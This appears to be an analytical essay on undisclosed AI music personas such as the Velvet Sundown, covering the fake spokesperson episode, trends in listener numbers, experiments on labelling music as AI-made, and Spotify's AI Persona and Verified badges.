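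On 2 July Frelon changed his story. In a phone interview with Rolling Stone, he posed as an "adjunct" member, said the band had used the song generator Suno and called the project an "art hoax". The next day he admitted that he had no connection with the band, which meant that an outsider had made up both the best-known denial and the first apparent confession.

Reporters could have caught Frelon in a minute or two. Bullshit Hunting's *A Free OSINT Lesson* points out that the band's Spotify page linked to a different X account, created in June, while Frelon's dated from March. Few journalists asked him about the second account, and he told those who did that the band was a collective with differing views. Journalists who interviewed him by email let the matter drop. By his own account, a Washington Post reporter pressed him harder on the phone and did not seem fully convinced.

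On 1 July, whoever ran the official accounts posted an AI-generated video to promote a third album and stated that theirs were the only genuine accounts. After the Rolling Stone interview, they complained that someone was trying to "hijack the identity" of the band. Blunt's *The Velvet Sundown’s “Spokesperson” Is As Fake As The AI ‘Band’* reports that they also disputed what Frelon had said about AI. This was the closest they came to a denial, and Frelon's statements about AI were essentially true. Yet the official X profile already described the band as "Not quite human. Not quite machine."

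The band admitted using AI on 5 July, according to The Fader, or 3 July, according to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*. A new biography called the band "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" and acknowledged that AI had helped to make the characters, voices, music and lyrics. It described the project as an artistic provocation, not a trick. Reddit users, reporters and Deezer had already exposed the use of AI, so the biography confirmed it too late to be useful as disclosure.

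The new biography also left out who had made the music. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV*, a report for the entertainment-data company Luminate, still listed the creator as unidentified the following March (Schomer, 2026). Disappointed fans therefore can't blame a named person, as Milli Vanilli's fans could blame Frank Farian, or choose to avoid that person's later work.

### What the listener numbers can show

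Spotify's "monthly listeners" figure counts the different people who played an artist at least once in the previous 28 days. The band's figure was still rising three weeks after the admission, when Times of San Diego's *The Velvet Sundown* (2025) estimated that the band had earned almost $24,000 in royalties from about 6 million streams in its first five weeks. The listener figure had dropped sharply by September. Andrés Azcoitia (2025), who recorded the later figure, cautioned that it was hard to say how many of the remaining listeners liked the music and how many were just curious about AI.

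| When (2025) | What had happened | Monthly listeners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late June | First warnings on social media | about 300,000 | BGR |
| End of June | Press coverage spreading | over 400,000, then over 550,000 | Stereogum, BGR |
| About 3 July | Frelon's confession | over 750,000 | Bullshit Hunting |
| About 4 July | Official accounts had disowned Frelon | over 800,000 | Blunt |
| 7 July | Two days after the admission | about 1 million | The Fader |
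| After 14 July | Third album, *Paper Sun Rebellion* | over 1.4 million | Berklee |
| 26 July | Three weeks after the admission | nearly 1.5 million | Times of San Diego |
| September | New biography in place | about 400,000 | Andrés Azcoitia |

The count rose by almost half in the three weeks after the admission, and the press coverage seems to have brought people in. The later fall of nearly three-quarters could reflect a collapse in trust or the way Spotify calculates the count. If 400,000 people listened regularly and another million played one song in July because they had read about the band, the count would fall from 1.4 million in July to 400,000 by early September without any regular listeners leaving.

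The stream totals suggest that people listened out of curiosity. OC&C's *AI in Music Machines vs Musicians* (2026), a consultancy's report, puts the band's Spotify streams at about 8 million for the year to December 2025. If some 6 million of those came in the first five weeks, about 2 million were left for the following five months. That is 400,000 a month, or about one play a month for each of September's listeners. The figures are rounded and come from different sources, so this is a rough guide at best, but people who play one song a month are hardly attached enough to a band to feel betrayed.

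Playlists also affect the listener count. An act that drops out of a few large playlists loses listeners who never chose it and may not know its name. The Blaze's *Fakelash* reported that Spotify had stopped displaying the second album, which would also have cut plays, though this is one outlet's account. Bots are another possible factor, but there is no evidence that the Velvet Sundown's owner bought plays. Frelon described an experiment a year earlier in which he and a friend put an AI band on Spotify and bought automated plays. The purchases seemed to prompt Spotify's algorithm to recommend the songs to real users, but those plays soon dwindled, even though nobody had exposed the band.

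To measure lost trust, a researcher would need to estimate what the band's audience would have done without the exposure, for example by tracking listening to similar AI acts that had not been exposed. Without that comparison, it would help to know whether people who saved the songs before the exposure kept playing them afterwards. Spotify has that data but has not published it.

### What listeners felt deceived about

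No survey asked the band's listeners what bothered them, so the evidence comes from press reports and online comments. Ben Camp, who teaches songwriting at Berklee College of Music, was surprised by how much of the discussion concerned the artist's identity and how little concerned the music, lyrics or performance. Critics did call the songs bland, but that is a complaint about quality rather than deception. The absence of any people behind the band set the Reddit users searching.

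Much of the anger about the denial was misdirected. Frelon wrote his thread as "rage-bait" and received mostly hostile replies from people who thought he spoke for the band. Mouriquand's article introduces the Velvet Sundown as a band that lied about being AI-generated, and its most striking quotations come from Frelon. Such coverage gave readers reason to think the band less honest than its own statements showed. Even without a denial of using AI, those statements were misleading because they presented four invented musicians, with names and instruments, as real.

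Some of the objections would also have applied to an openly labelled AI band. Borg (2026), in *I’m giving all the profits to real musicians, whose work AI stole*, reported that human musicians had formed a tribute band to re-record the Velvet Sundown's songs. As the title suggests, they objected to AI companies using music without permission.

### Sienna Rose, Breaking Rust and Broken Avenue

Sienna Rose, a later act, released a first EP in September 2025 and at least 45 songs by the end of the year. The singer first appeared as a white, red-haired singer-songwriter, then as a brunette, and finally as a Black R&B singer. Once the R&B songs succeeded, the two earlier versions disappeared from most streaming services. The songs became popular on Spotify in early 2026, and reporters soon concluded that the singer was probably AI-generated. The maker stayed anonymous, and it isn't clear how the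 reports affected the audience. The changes in appearance suggest that someone was testing which persona would sell.

Breaking Rust, the AI country act that topped a Billboard sales chart in November 2025, has been more open. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) counts it among "self-disclosed" AI projects, and Schomer names its creator as Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor. Many listeners heard about the AI only from the press, but if any left, there were too few to show up in the totals. OC&C credits the act with over 50 million Spotify streams in the year to December 2025, more than six times the Velvet Sundown's total. Paste's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026), which summarises a study by the video-editing company Kapwing, still listed it among the big earners in July 2026.

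Broken Avenue, an AI metalcore act with more than 127,000 Spotify listeners, faced a different complaint. OECD's *AI-Generated Metal Band Accused of Plagiarizing Real Artists on Spotify* (2026) records accusations that the act copied the music and artwork of real bands, including Knocked Loose and Counterparts.

Of the 14 popular AI acts on Schomer's list, the nine with a named human creator had averaged about 36 million streams each in the United States by 26 February 2026, and the five without one had averaged about 39 million. This is weak evidence about how disclosure affects popularity, because the list includes only successful acts, a few acts dominate each average, and listeners may not know a creator who is named in an industry report. The Velvet Sundown, the most famous of the 14, had the fewest streams, at 4.39 million.

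### The fall in interest in AI music

Luminate's surveys show opinion turning against AI music over the same period. Luminate asked Americans aged 13 and over who had heard of generative AI whether knowing that music was made with it would make them more or less interested in listening. Net interest, the share who were more interested minus the share who were less interested, fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. Among the youngest listeners, Generations Z and Alpha, it fell from −6% to −16%. The share who were indifferent held steady, so the shift was from more interested to less interested.

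The overall fall is probably real, though it may be smaller than the measured 7 points. About 1,700 people answered each survey. If the samples were random and about a third of people were indifferent, the margin of error on the change is roughly 5.5 points. The youngest group had fewer than 500 people in each survey, and its fall of 10 points is within the margin of error of nearly 11. A separate set of questions supports the result for that group, whose net comfort with AI fell by 14 to 21 points on all five uses surveyed, from song lyrics to imitating a human artist.

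The Velvet Sundown was exposed between the two surveys, but the surveys do not show whether that caused the fall. Luminate did not ask people why they had changed their minds, and there was no comparison group that had missed the scandal. Schomer thinks that musicians' campaigns against AI, general fatigue with AI and young people's worries about jobs may all have contributed. The report also suggests, without data, that listeners may feel deceived when they later learn that a song was AI-made.

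The question also measures the wrong thing for most arguments about spillover, because it covers only music that people know is AI-made. If exposed fakes did cause the fall in interest, the sellers who suffered would be honest AI acts, such as one that labels every song. The usual concern is that listeners have become more suspicious of unknown human musicians, but the survey didn't measure that. It didn't record behaviour either. Breaking Rust gained most of its listeners in the autumn, while stated interest was falling, and many of them may not have known the music was AI-made.

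A survey that found growing suspicion of new human artists would have to rule out causes other than AI. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports that the marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects admitted to running fake fan accounts for musicians. Its clients included the rock band Geese, whose singer says the label hired the agency only to repost clips of the band's performances. Geese are human and sell out their concerts, but the story still made people distrust acts that become popular overnight. A better test would show some listeners a report about an exposed AI band and others an unrelated story, then ask both groups whether an unfamiliar human singer is real and whether they would pay to hear more.

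## Experiments that label music as made by AI

An AI label gives listeners new information only if they can't already hear that AI made the song. The best-known figure, which suggests that hardly anyone can, comes from a weak test. Experiments that keep the music the same and vary only the label are more useful because they isolate the effect of what listeners believe about it. The Velvet Sundown case offered no such comparison.

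### Whether listeners can tell

In October 2025 the research firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer. Each participant heard two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track, and tried to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% couldn't tell the difference. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three tracks were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. O'Brien, in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, explains that a listener who classified two of the three tracks correctly still counted as failing.

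Only 3% of the participants got all three tracks right, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Many of them probably made the same mistake, for example by calling every track human, or by taking the old recording for the fake. The results of a three-track test therefore depend mostly on how misleading those tracks are. O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, and several thought one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they called it real. The ten listeners classified 43% of the tracks correctly, but with only 30 judgements that is compatible with chance.

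*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of music. It paired songs that users of the generator Suno had posted on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Listeners could answer that AI had made the first song, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't say. The analysis covered 308 people who passed an attention check and recognised none of the songs in the four pairs that counted.

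Listeners heard pairs of songs, each containing exactly one AI song, but picked out a single song as the AI one in only 57% of their answers. When they did, they were right 53% of the time for randomly matched pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike. All their other answers were wrong, so overall they were right about a third of the time (57% of answers × 60% accuracy ≈ 34%).

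Similar pairs may be easier to tell apart because the songs share a genre and mood, so the remaining differences are more likely to come from the generator. Someone listening to a playlist has no matched human song for comparison, so the 53% figure probably better reflects ordinary listening. The evidence for an advantage with similar pairs is also uncertain. Figueiredo and colleagues chose the ten similar pairs by hand, and the advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.10) once they allowed for differences between pairs and between listeners.

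Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music services were more often right. Older listeners were more often wrong. People who explained their answers mostly wrote about the voices and the lyrics. Accuracy rose to 75% on similar pairs with lyrics, so a synthetic singer may be easier to recognize than a synthetic backing track.

That advantage may not last. The Reddit songs date from February 2025 at the latest, and generators have improved since. *Melody or Machine* (2025) describes a website where people compared two songs without knowing their origin. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Songs from the generator Udio in their new collection scored 1,093, against 887 for Udio songs from an earlier benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, listeners would choose the newer song in about 77%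 of direct comparisons. The new songs from Udio and another generator, Riffusion, also scored higher than the human-made songs. The researchers treated these scores as a measure of realism, though listeners may partly have been choosing the song they liked better.

### The same piece under two labels

Most listeners can't reliably tell whether music was made by AI, so a researcher can attach a false label to a piece and most people will believe it. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (Wu and Holmes, 2026) reports two preregistered studies with a total of 399 participants in the United States, the second of which used false labels. Wu and Holmes studied whether people imagine a story while listening to instrumental music, as many listeners do without being asked.

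Wu and Holmes's first study had no labels. Ninety-nine people heard six one-minute clips by composers including Beethoven, Debussy and Schoenberg, rendered with software instruments so that AI authorship would seem plausible. Participants knew only that either a computer or a human had composed each clip. After each one, they reported whether they had imagined a story, how engaging it was, whether they thought the composer was a computer or a human, and how confident they were. Wu and Holmes combined the last two answers into a score from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human).

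Schoenberg's clip got the most computer-like score, −54, though all six composers were human. Most participants had imagined stories for some clips but not others, and they gave the clips that prompted a story an average score of 25 and the others −17. Someone who has just imagined a vivid story may conclude that a human must have written the music, and an atonal piece may both sound artificial and suggest no story. The difference therefore doesn't show that believing in a human composer helps people imagine stories.

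The second study dealt with this problem by using labels to set what listeners believed about who composed the music. Three hundred people heard eight piano clips. Four were by human composers, and Wu and Holmes had generated the other four with AIVA, a music-composition program, using the human pieces as models. The label "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI" stayed on the screen while each clip played. Half the labels were false, and each listener heard two clips for every combination of label and true composer.

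People imagined a story for 57% of the clips labeled as human-made and 50% of those labeled as AI-made. On a six-point scale, they rated how engaging the story was at an average of 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The true composer made no detectable difference to either result. Both effects of the label are small. The difference in engagement is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the two sets of ratings overlap almost completely.

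The label had a larger effect on whether the music seemed to be trying to express something. Wu and Holmes's supplement, *AI-Composed Music & Imagined Narratives*, gives average ratings of 4.14 out of 6 under the human label and 3.78 under the AI label. Once the analysis controlled for these ratings and for listeners' general impressions such as enjoyment, the label no longer predicted whether they imagined a story. This suggests that the AI label discourages stories by making people think nobody meant anything by the music. However, the same listeners gave all the ratings, so one answer may have influenced the next. The result gives some support to Dutton's view that listeners respond to the person behind a performance, though AI-labelled clips still prompted stories half the time.

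The supplement also reports two experiments that replaced the bare label with a short account of how the piece was made. In one, listeners imagined stories for 56% of the clips credited to a human and 51% of those credited to AI. In the other, the figures were 61% and 59%. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Wu and Holmes caution that both experiments were too weak to show whether a bare label works better than an explanation.

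Neither of the two main studies measured plays, skips or purchases. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* is accurate about this, but "engage" in its title is easy to misread. In the streaming business, engagement usually means how much people play and save music, whereas the experiments measured agreement with statements such as "I imagined a vivid story". Someone can play a song every day as background music without imagining anything, so the results don't show that a label would reduce streaming.

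### Ratings, relistening and willingness to pay

In *When Music is Made by AI*, the economists Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) came closer to measuring what listeners would do. They ran three studies with German-speaking participants. In the first, they surveyed 2,000 people in 2018 and 2021, before AI-generated songs were common, and most did not object to AI-composed music.

The next study, in 2024, had 425 participants and used electronic dance music, some with vocals and some without. Telling listeners that AI had made the music did not lower their ratings of songs or playlists. This result doesn't rule out a small drop in ratings. If the true effect were the size of the fall in story engagement that Wu and Holmes found, an experiment that split 425 people into two groups would detect it only about 40% of the time.

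The last study was larger, with 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music. Friedrichsen and colleagues used songs made by humans and songs made by AI, and told only some listeners which were which. As in the Brazilian study by Figueiredo and colleagues, listeners generally couldn't tell the two apart. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and were willing to pay about as much for them as for human ones. When listeners knew that AI had made a song, they were less inclined to hear it again and would pay less for it. In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Friedrichsen and colleagues add that pop listeners accounted for most of the decline.

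This is the most direct evidence in music that truthful disclosure costs the seller money. A seller who doesn't expect to be caught might stay silent, since the undisclosed AI songs did no worse than human ones.

Willingness to pay is a better guide to behaviour than a liking score, but the two don't always move together. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave readers a story labelled as AI-written or human-written. The AI label lowered readers' assessments of the story, but not the time they spent reading it or the amount they would pay, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Music and fiction may differ in this respect, and the two teams may have asked people to pay in different ways.

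### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

If people like a song more under a human label than under an AI label, the AI label may put them off or the human label may attract them. An experiment needs a neutral group to separate these two effects, and Wu and Holmes's second study had none.

In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) used Suno and Stable Audio to generate 76 instrumental excerpts in 15 styles, from trance to bossa nova. Each of 178 participants rated 18 excerpts. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music. They told a second group that the excerpts came from film soundtracks, which implied human composers without stating it. They told the remaining participants, falsely, that some of the music was human and some AI, and asked them to guess the origin of each excerpt.

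Average liking on a five-point scale was 3.15 in the soundtrack group, 2.87 in the AI group and 2.89 among the guessers. The AI group and the guessers gave almost the same ratings, so the AI label does not seem to have lowered liking. Only the soundtrack description changed the ratings, and it raised them. These results suggest that listeners like music more when they believe a human made it, and that an AI label mostly just prevents that increase.

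That reading has two problems. As Stammer and colleagues point out, people tend to associate film music with pleasant things, so some of the bonus may come from the link to film rather than to humans. The guessers also knew that some of the music was AI-made and were trying to identify it, so they may have rated everything lower. A listener who finds a song on a playlist is usually less suspicious.

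Stammer and colleagues concluded that attitudes towards AI mattered more than the label. When they controlled for personality, musical habits and attitudes towards AI, the gap between the soundtrack and AI groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). People who were more positive about AI also liked the music more in all three groups. But controlling for these factors reduced the gap only from 0.28 points to 0.21, with a margin of error from just below zero to 0.43. This is an imprecise estimate of a modest effect, not good evidence that the label has no effect. The researchers also measured attitudes at the end of the session, when the label and the music could already have influenced them. The choice of generator mattered more than the label, since Suno's excerpts scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

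Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, played 152 participants two calm pieces and two upbeat ones. Suno had generated one piece in each pair, and a producer at the wellness-music company Myndstream had composed the other. One group saw correct labels and another saw the labels swapped. A third saw no labels and had to guess, and the researchers recorded their guesses. The table shows how many participants preferred the AI piece in each pair.

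| What listeners saw | Preferred the calm AI piece | Preferred the upbeat AI piece |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 41% | 37% |
| No labels | 69% | 39% |
| Swapped labels | 72% | 50% |

For the calm pair, listeners without labels chose much as if they had been told that the AI piece was human, and 76% of them did take it for the human one. For the upbeat pair, more than half identified both pieces correctly, and their choices were close to those of the group with correct labels. The effect of a label therefore seems to depend on what the listener would have assumed without it. A true label corrected a mistake about the calm pair and changed many people's preference, but most listeners had already identified the upbeat pieces correctly.

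The evidence for this pattern is weak. Each group had only about 50 people, and each mood had only one pair of pieces. The difference between correct and swapped labels was significant, but the difference between correct labels and no labels was not. The guessers may also have assumed that the piece they liked better was the human one, so their preference may have influenced their guess rather than the reverse. The labelled groups don't have this problem because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

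Still, this would explain why a neutral group sometimes behaves like the human-labelled listeners and sometimes like the AI-labelled ones. If people assume that songs are made by humans, an unlabelled song already gets the human bonus, and an AI label looks like a penalty because it removes that bonus. The label removes very little when people suspect every song, as Stammer's guessers presumably did. An undisclosed AI persona benefits when listeners assume that songs are made by humans, because it gets a bonus meant for human singers.

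This also makes the disclosure penalty harder to use as a measure of trust. If exposed fakes made listeners suspicious of all unknown singers, the gap between labelled AI songs and unlabelled songs would shrink. AI acts would then lose less by disclosing, but only because listeners trusted honest new musicians less.

### Why the results differ

Genre is one likely reason. Friedrichsen and colleagues found the fall mainly among pop listeners and not in the earlier test with electronic dance music. Stammer and colleagues cite a similar result from Shank and colleagues (2023), who found that AI authorship lowered liking for classical excerpts but not for electronic ones. Shank's team thought that electronic music already sounds AI-made, so the label adds little. This fits the idea that a label's effect depends on what listeners already believe. However, Stammer and colleagues found no difference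 between genres, though they had few ratings for each style because they spread 178 people over 15 styles.

*Liking Without Endorsing*, which reports three experiments, found that people expected less from AI music before hearing it, but that authorship affected their judgement less once they had listened. Surveys mostly measure expectations. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, yet 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. If expectations matter most before the first play, a label next to the play button could harm a song more than the same label in the credits. None of these experiments tested where the label appears.

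In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's experiment, labels changed which piece people preferred, but not which piece they thought better at calming or cheering them up. Between 53% and 63% of each group chose the human piece as better at this. A company that sells music for relaxation might see less of a disclosure penalty than a record label, though a test with four pieces is too small to establish this.

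Some experiments may also lead participants to make a comparison that ordinary listeners don't make. In Wu and Holmes's second study, the label changed from clip to clip, so participants could easily tell what the researchers were testing and may have answered as they thought they should. Stammer and colleagues gave each person a single description for all the music. This hides the comparison but makes small effects harder to detect, because people use rating scales differently.

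AI labels do not always lower ratings. Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, describes an experiment in Singapore in which all the pop songs were AI-generated, but some were labeled as made by humans. Listeners reported more happiness, interest, awe and energy for the songs labeled as AI. They may have expected little from AI and been pleasantly surprised, or attitudes to AI music may be warmer in Singapore than in Germany or the United States. The disclosure penalty may therefore not be the same everywhere.

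### Songs without singers

These experiments all labelled music, but none introduced listeners to an invented singer with a name, a photograph and a life story and then revealed that the singer did not exist. The label "Composer: AI" corrects a mistaken belief about how the music was made, but buyers of an AI persona's music also wrongly believe that the singer is a real person. The experiments therefore did not test a disclosure like Spotify's persona badge.

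*AI performer bias* (Ansani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the case of an undisclosed AI persona. Participants rated identical piano performances more highly when they believed the performer was human rather than an AI. When asked what differences they had noticed, they described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that did not exist. Bryce Morrison made the same kind of mistake in his contradictory reviews of the "Hatto" Rachmaninov recording. But a performer in an experiment has no biography or fans, so learning that one is an AI probably affects listeners less than learning it about an artist they follow.

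Most of the music was also instrumental, including all the music used by Wu and Holmes, Stammer and colleagues, and Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri. Popular AI personas sing, and listeners who write to Xania Monet are responding to lyrics about a person's life. A minute of piano music from an unnamed composer gives listeners little to become attached to. The small effects in these experiments may therefore understate the effect of disclosure on an established act. They could also overstate it, since fans who already love the songs have more reason to keep listening than paid participants do.

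Very few researchers have studied listeners who heard the music first and learned later that AI had made it. Stammer and colleagues mention one experiment, by Tubadji and colleagues (2021), in which people rated the same pieces before and after learning where they came from, and rated the AI pieces less favourably. This is closer to what happened to the Velvet Sundown's audience than an on-screen label is, but the listeners had not been following an artist for months, and they learned about the AI from researchers rather than the press.

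Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri came closer to studying how listeners react when a deception is exposed, though that was not their aim. They gave one group false labels, then told those listeners afterwards and asked them to reflect on it. But a research team had deceived them, not a band or record label whose next release they might decide not to buy.

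## Spotify's AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced the AI Persona badge, a label for artists whose public identity is an AI-generated, photorealistic human. The badge applies to the artist rather than the song, and Spotify began showing it to listeners in mid-September. By default, Spotify stops recommending music by artists with the badge.

The company was more relaxed a year earlier. In August 2025, soon after the Velvet Sundown affair, Michigan Public quoted Spotify's position that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work", whether under real names or pseudonyms. Spotify still lets artists present themselves as they like, but it now tells listeners when the person pictured doesn't exist and reserves its promotion for other artists.

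### How a profile gets the badge

The simplest route is self-declaration. Since 11 August, artists have had an AI Persona switch in the settings of Spotify for Artists, the tool they use to manage their profiles. At first, they had to contact Spotify to undo a declaration. By November, according to Hypebot's *Spotify AI Persona Badge* (2026), the company had published steps for removing one made by accident.

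Spotify also reviews profiles itself, checking whether the name and imagery appear to represent a photorealistic AI-generated person. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that human reviewers use "AI investigative tools". They began with artists above a certain audience size because, Spotify said, the labels would then cover most of the profiles people visit. The company hasn't published the threshold.

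An artist who declares an AI persona gets the label "AI Persona", and one whom Spotify identifies gets "Likely AI Persona". The marketing trade site PPC Land (2026) suggests that Spotify added "likely" for legal reasons, since it takes on more liability by judging somebody's identity than by passing on what the artist has declared.

Spotify notifies an artist after applying the "Likely" label. The artist can then confirm the label by making a declaration, or appeal it, in which case Spotify has the final say. If the artist does nothing, the label stays. Spotify also tells artists that it may review a profile again if they change the name, picture or biography.

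Spotify planned to show the badge on artist profiles, in search results and beside songs in playlists. Listeners have to tap it to find out whether the artist declared the persona. Playlist badges seem to have arrived late, because Spotify's help page for listeners described them as "coming soon". Hypebot's November guide lists playlists and the now-playing screen among the places where the badge appears, but adds that the rollout is gradual and some listeners may not see any badges yet. Someone who came across a persona only through a playlist could easily have missed the label during the first weeks.

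### Verified by Spotify

In contrast to the AI Persona badge, the Verified by Spotify badge, launched on 30 April 2026, shows that an artist is human. Spotify normally expects at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three months in a row and 1,000 followers. The artist must also have a clean record under the platform's rules, no deceptive content in the biography, and public signs of a career, such as concert dates, merchandise or linked social accounts. Spotify makes exceptions for culturally important artists and some rising ones. Artists who use AI tools can qualify if they present themselves honestly, but profiles that appear to mainly represent AI personas can't.

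The audience criteria measure popularity, which is not evidence that an artist is human. The Velvet Sundown would have met the listener requirement in the summer of 2025, and it also had a linked social account. Concert dates are harder to fake, at least when the act has to perform in person. So the badge depends mostly on the reviewers' judgement.

By August, Spotify had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, covering more than 99% of the artists that listeners actively search for. But people search for names they already know, and an unfamiliar singer in a playlist may well have no badge of either kind. Spotify tells listeners that a missing Verified badge may only mean that the artist has too few listeners to qualify for review. An unlabelled profile could therefore belong to a beginner, a persona that Spotify hasn't reviewed, or an established act still waiting. Wieduwilt (2026),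 in *Spotify Verified by Spotify badge in 2026 excludes AI artists*, noted that Bomfunk MC's had about 2 million monthly listeners and no badge.

If listeners come to expect the Verified badge, new human musicians will lack the proof they need, like owners of undocumented paintings after a forgery scandal.

### Exclusion from recommendations

PPC Land distinguishes the badge, which is a disclosure, from the exclusion from recommendations, which is a sanction. Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its editorial playlists and its personalized ones, such as Discover Weekly and Release Radar. It makes an exception for listeners who have shown deliberate interest, for example by following the persona. An AI Persona therefore has to attract a listener before Spotify will recommend it to them, whereas other new artists can be discovered through recommendations.

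Spotify gave two reasons for the policy. The first is that listeners had told the company they disliked discovering that a human-seeming artist was AI-generated. The second is that its programming exists to promote "authentic artists building careers in music". The second reason is a choice about whom to support, and it would apply even if every listener knew what they were hearing.

The first reason supports exclusion because a badge informs only people who look at the screen, and many people play Discover Weekly while doing something else. If Spotify had only labelled the Velvet Sundown, many listeners would still have thought the band was human. Removing personas from these playlists reduces the number of people who hear one without noticing. Spotify could have achieved something similar, with less harm to personas that are openly AI, by asking listeners whether they want AI artists in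 their recommendations. Under the present rule, listeners have to follow a particular AI artist before it can appear there.

The exclusion covers Spotify's own recommendations, but the company has announced no equivalent rule for playlists compiled by users, like those that reportedly carried the Velvet Sundown's songs. The badge beside each song matters most in those playlists, so its late arrival there is a weakness. Spotify also announced no change to royalties, so a labelled persona still earns money from its plays.

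The policy will make the disclosure penalty harder to measure. If a persona's streams fall after it gets the badge, some of the loss will come from listeners who dislike AI and some from the missing recommendations. Spotify could use its own data for a cleaner test by comparing how much the artist's existing followers listened before and after the badge appeared, since it can still recommend the music to them.

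### What reason remains to declare

Artists who declare an AI persona lose the same recommendations as artists whom Spotify identifies as having one. If that were the only consequence, artists would be better off not declaring unless they were certain to be identified.

The difference between the labels is supposed to encourage artists to declare AI personas. Let R be the value of the lost recommendations, p the chance that Spotify identifies an undeclared persona, and d the additional harm from a label that says "Likely". An artist loses R by declaring and an average of p × (R + d) by staying silent, so declaring is better only if d is greater than R × (1 − p)/p. If Spotify catches half of undeclared personas, d has to exceed the whole value of the recommendations. If it catches 80%, d has to exceed a quarter of that value. One word, visible only to people who tap the badge, seems unlikely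 to do that much harm.

Artists can avoid even that small harm. If an artist confirms the "Likely" label by declaring, Spotify replaces it with "AI Persona". Hypebot advises operators that declaring "reads better to listeners than being caught", but listeners who tap the badge can't tell an artist who declared at the start from one who declared after getting the "Likely" label.

An undeclared persona also benefits from waiting because it keeps its recommendations until the review, and the followers it gains before then still count as interested listeners afterwards. Small acts have the least reason to declare, since the reviews begin with acts that have larger audiences and new acts need recommendations most.

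There are still some reasons to declare. A persona that finds its audience on social media, or among people who already want AI music, loses little from the exclusion. An act that has declared can't be exposed for concealment, as the Velvet Sundown was. Some sellers may be legally required to disclose, and others will prefer to be honest.

Spotify receives tens of thousands of AI credits each day and hopes that artists will declare personas as readily. The comparison is doubtful, because Spotify did not announce any loss of recommendations for artists who file credits. The persona rule currently depends almost entirely on the reviewers. To encourage early declarations, Spotify could keep a visible record of who declared before the review and exclude undeclared personas for longer.

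### Hard cases

Spotify chose to judge identity because it thinks it can clearly determine whether a profile represents an actual human, whereas artists use AI in their music to widely varying degrees. PPC Land adds that a portrait stays the same when a new music generator comes out, so Spotify avoids the constant updating that automatic detection of AI music requires. But image generators improve too. Once generated portraits no longer have obvious flaws like the Velvet Sundown's, reviewers will have to look for other evidence that a musician is real, such as concerts and interviews, and new human musicians often have little of it.

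In August, PPC Land listed as an open question how Spotify would treat a real singer who uses a generated portrait. Spotify has since clarified that the badge doesn't apply to artists who only use AI tools if the profile represents a real person. That answers the question in principle, but a reviewer who sees a synthetic face on a profile still has to find out whether there is a singer behind it. If the reviewer gets it wrong, the singer has to appeal, and Spotify hasn't published the standard of proof. The decision is harder still if the portrait shows someone much younger than the singer, or a different person altogether. Spotify exempts stage names, but it isn't clear whether it would treat an invented face as part of one.

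Xania Monet seems to fall within the definition, and fans who write letters to Xania are making the kind of mistake the badge is meant to prevent. The badge wouldn't deny that Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics, since Spotify explains that the music behind a badged profile may be fully human-made. But under the exclusion, Jones would lose the same recommendations as an anonymous uploader who wrote nothing. She might avoid the exclusion by putting her own photograph on the profile and keeping Xania as a stage name. The singing would still be Suno's, but it would be an improvement for listeners to know who was responsible for the songs.

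Drawn characters such as Gorillaz are exempt from the AI Persona badge. Gorillaz are also verified, as are Daft Punk and the masked producer Marshmello. Wieduwilt thought that Spotify had broken its own rule by verifying angelbaby, a virtual artist with an animated bunny as a mascot and 487,772 monthly listeners. Olivia B. Moore, an AI artist with "real photos" and an audience of about the same size, had no verification badge. The two decisions look less inconsistent under the August definition, because a cartoon bunny doesn't lead listeners to think the artist is a real person. Reviewers may already have been using something like the photorealism test in April, though Spotify hadn't published one.

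Wieduwilt also sees inconsistency in the lack of badges for two voice clones that the singers themselves had approved, Imogen Heap's ai.mogen and Grimes AI. However, Heap's clone had only 8,529 monthly listeners, which is below the normal threshold, so its missing badge doesn't show much. The clones are still hard to classify because they use the voice of a real, consenting musician, and so hardly represent a person who doesn't exist, but the musician isn't singing. They probably belong among the profiles with neither badge.

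The badge works worst for AI catalogues with no face. 404 Media described Qajar Jazz, a channel that was releasing hours of Iranian jazz every week and had 29,579 monthly listeners on Spotify. Its YouTube videos carried an AI label in the small print, but its Spotify music did not. If a profile like this uses patterned artwork instead of a portrait, the badge has no photorealistic human to mark, whatever listeners assume about the players. Spotify treats some of these catalogues as spam. Tubefilter (2026) reports that a Spotify executive told the press the company tags "slop", removes it from recommendations and deletes the worst of it. Carefully made AI jazz might escape that filter as well as the badge.

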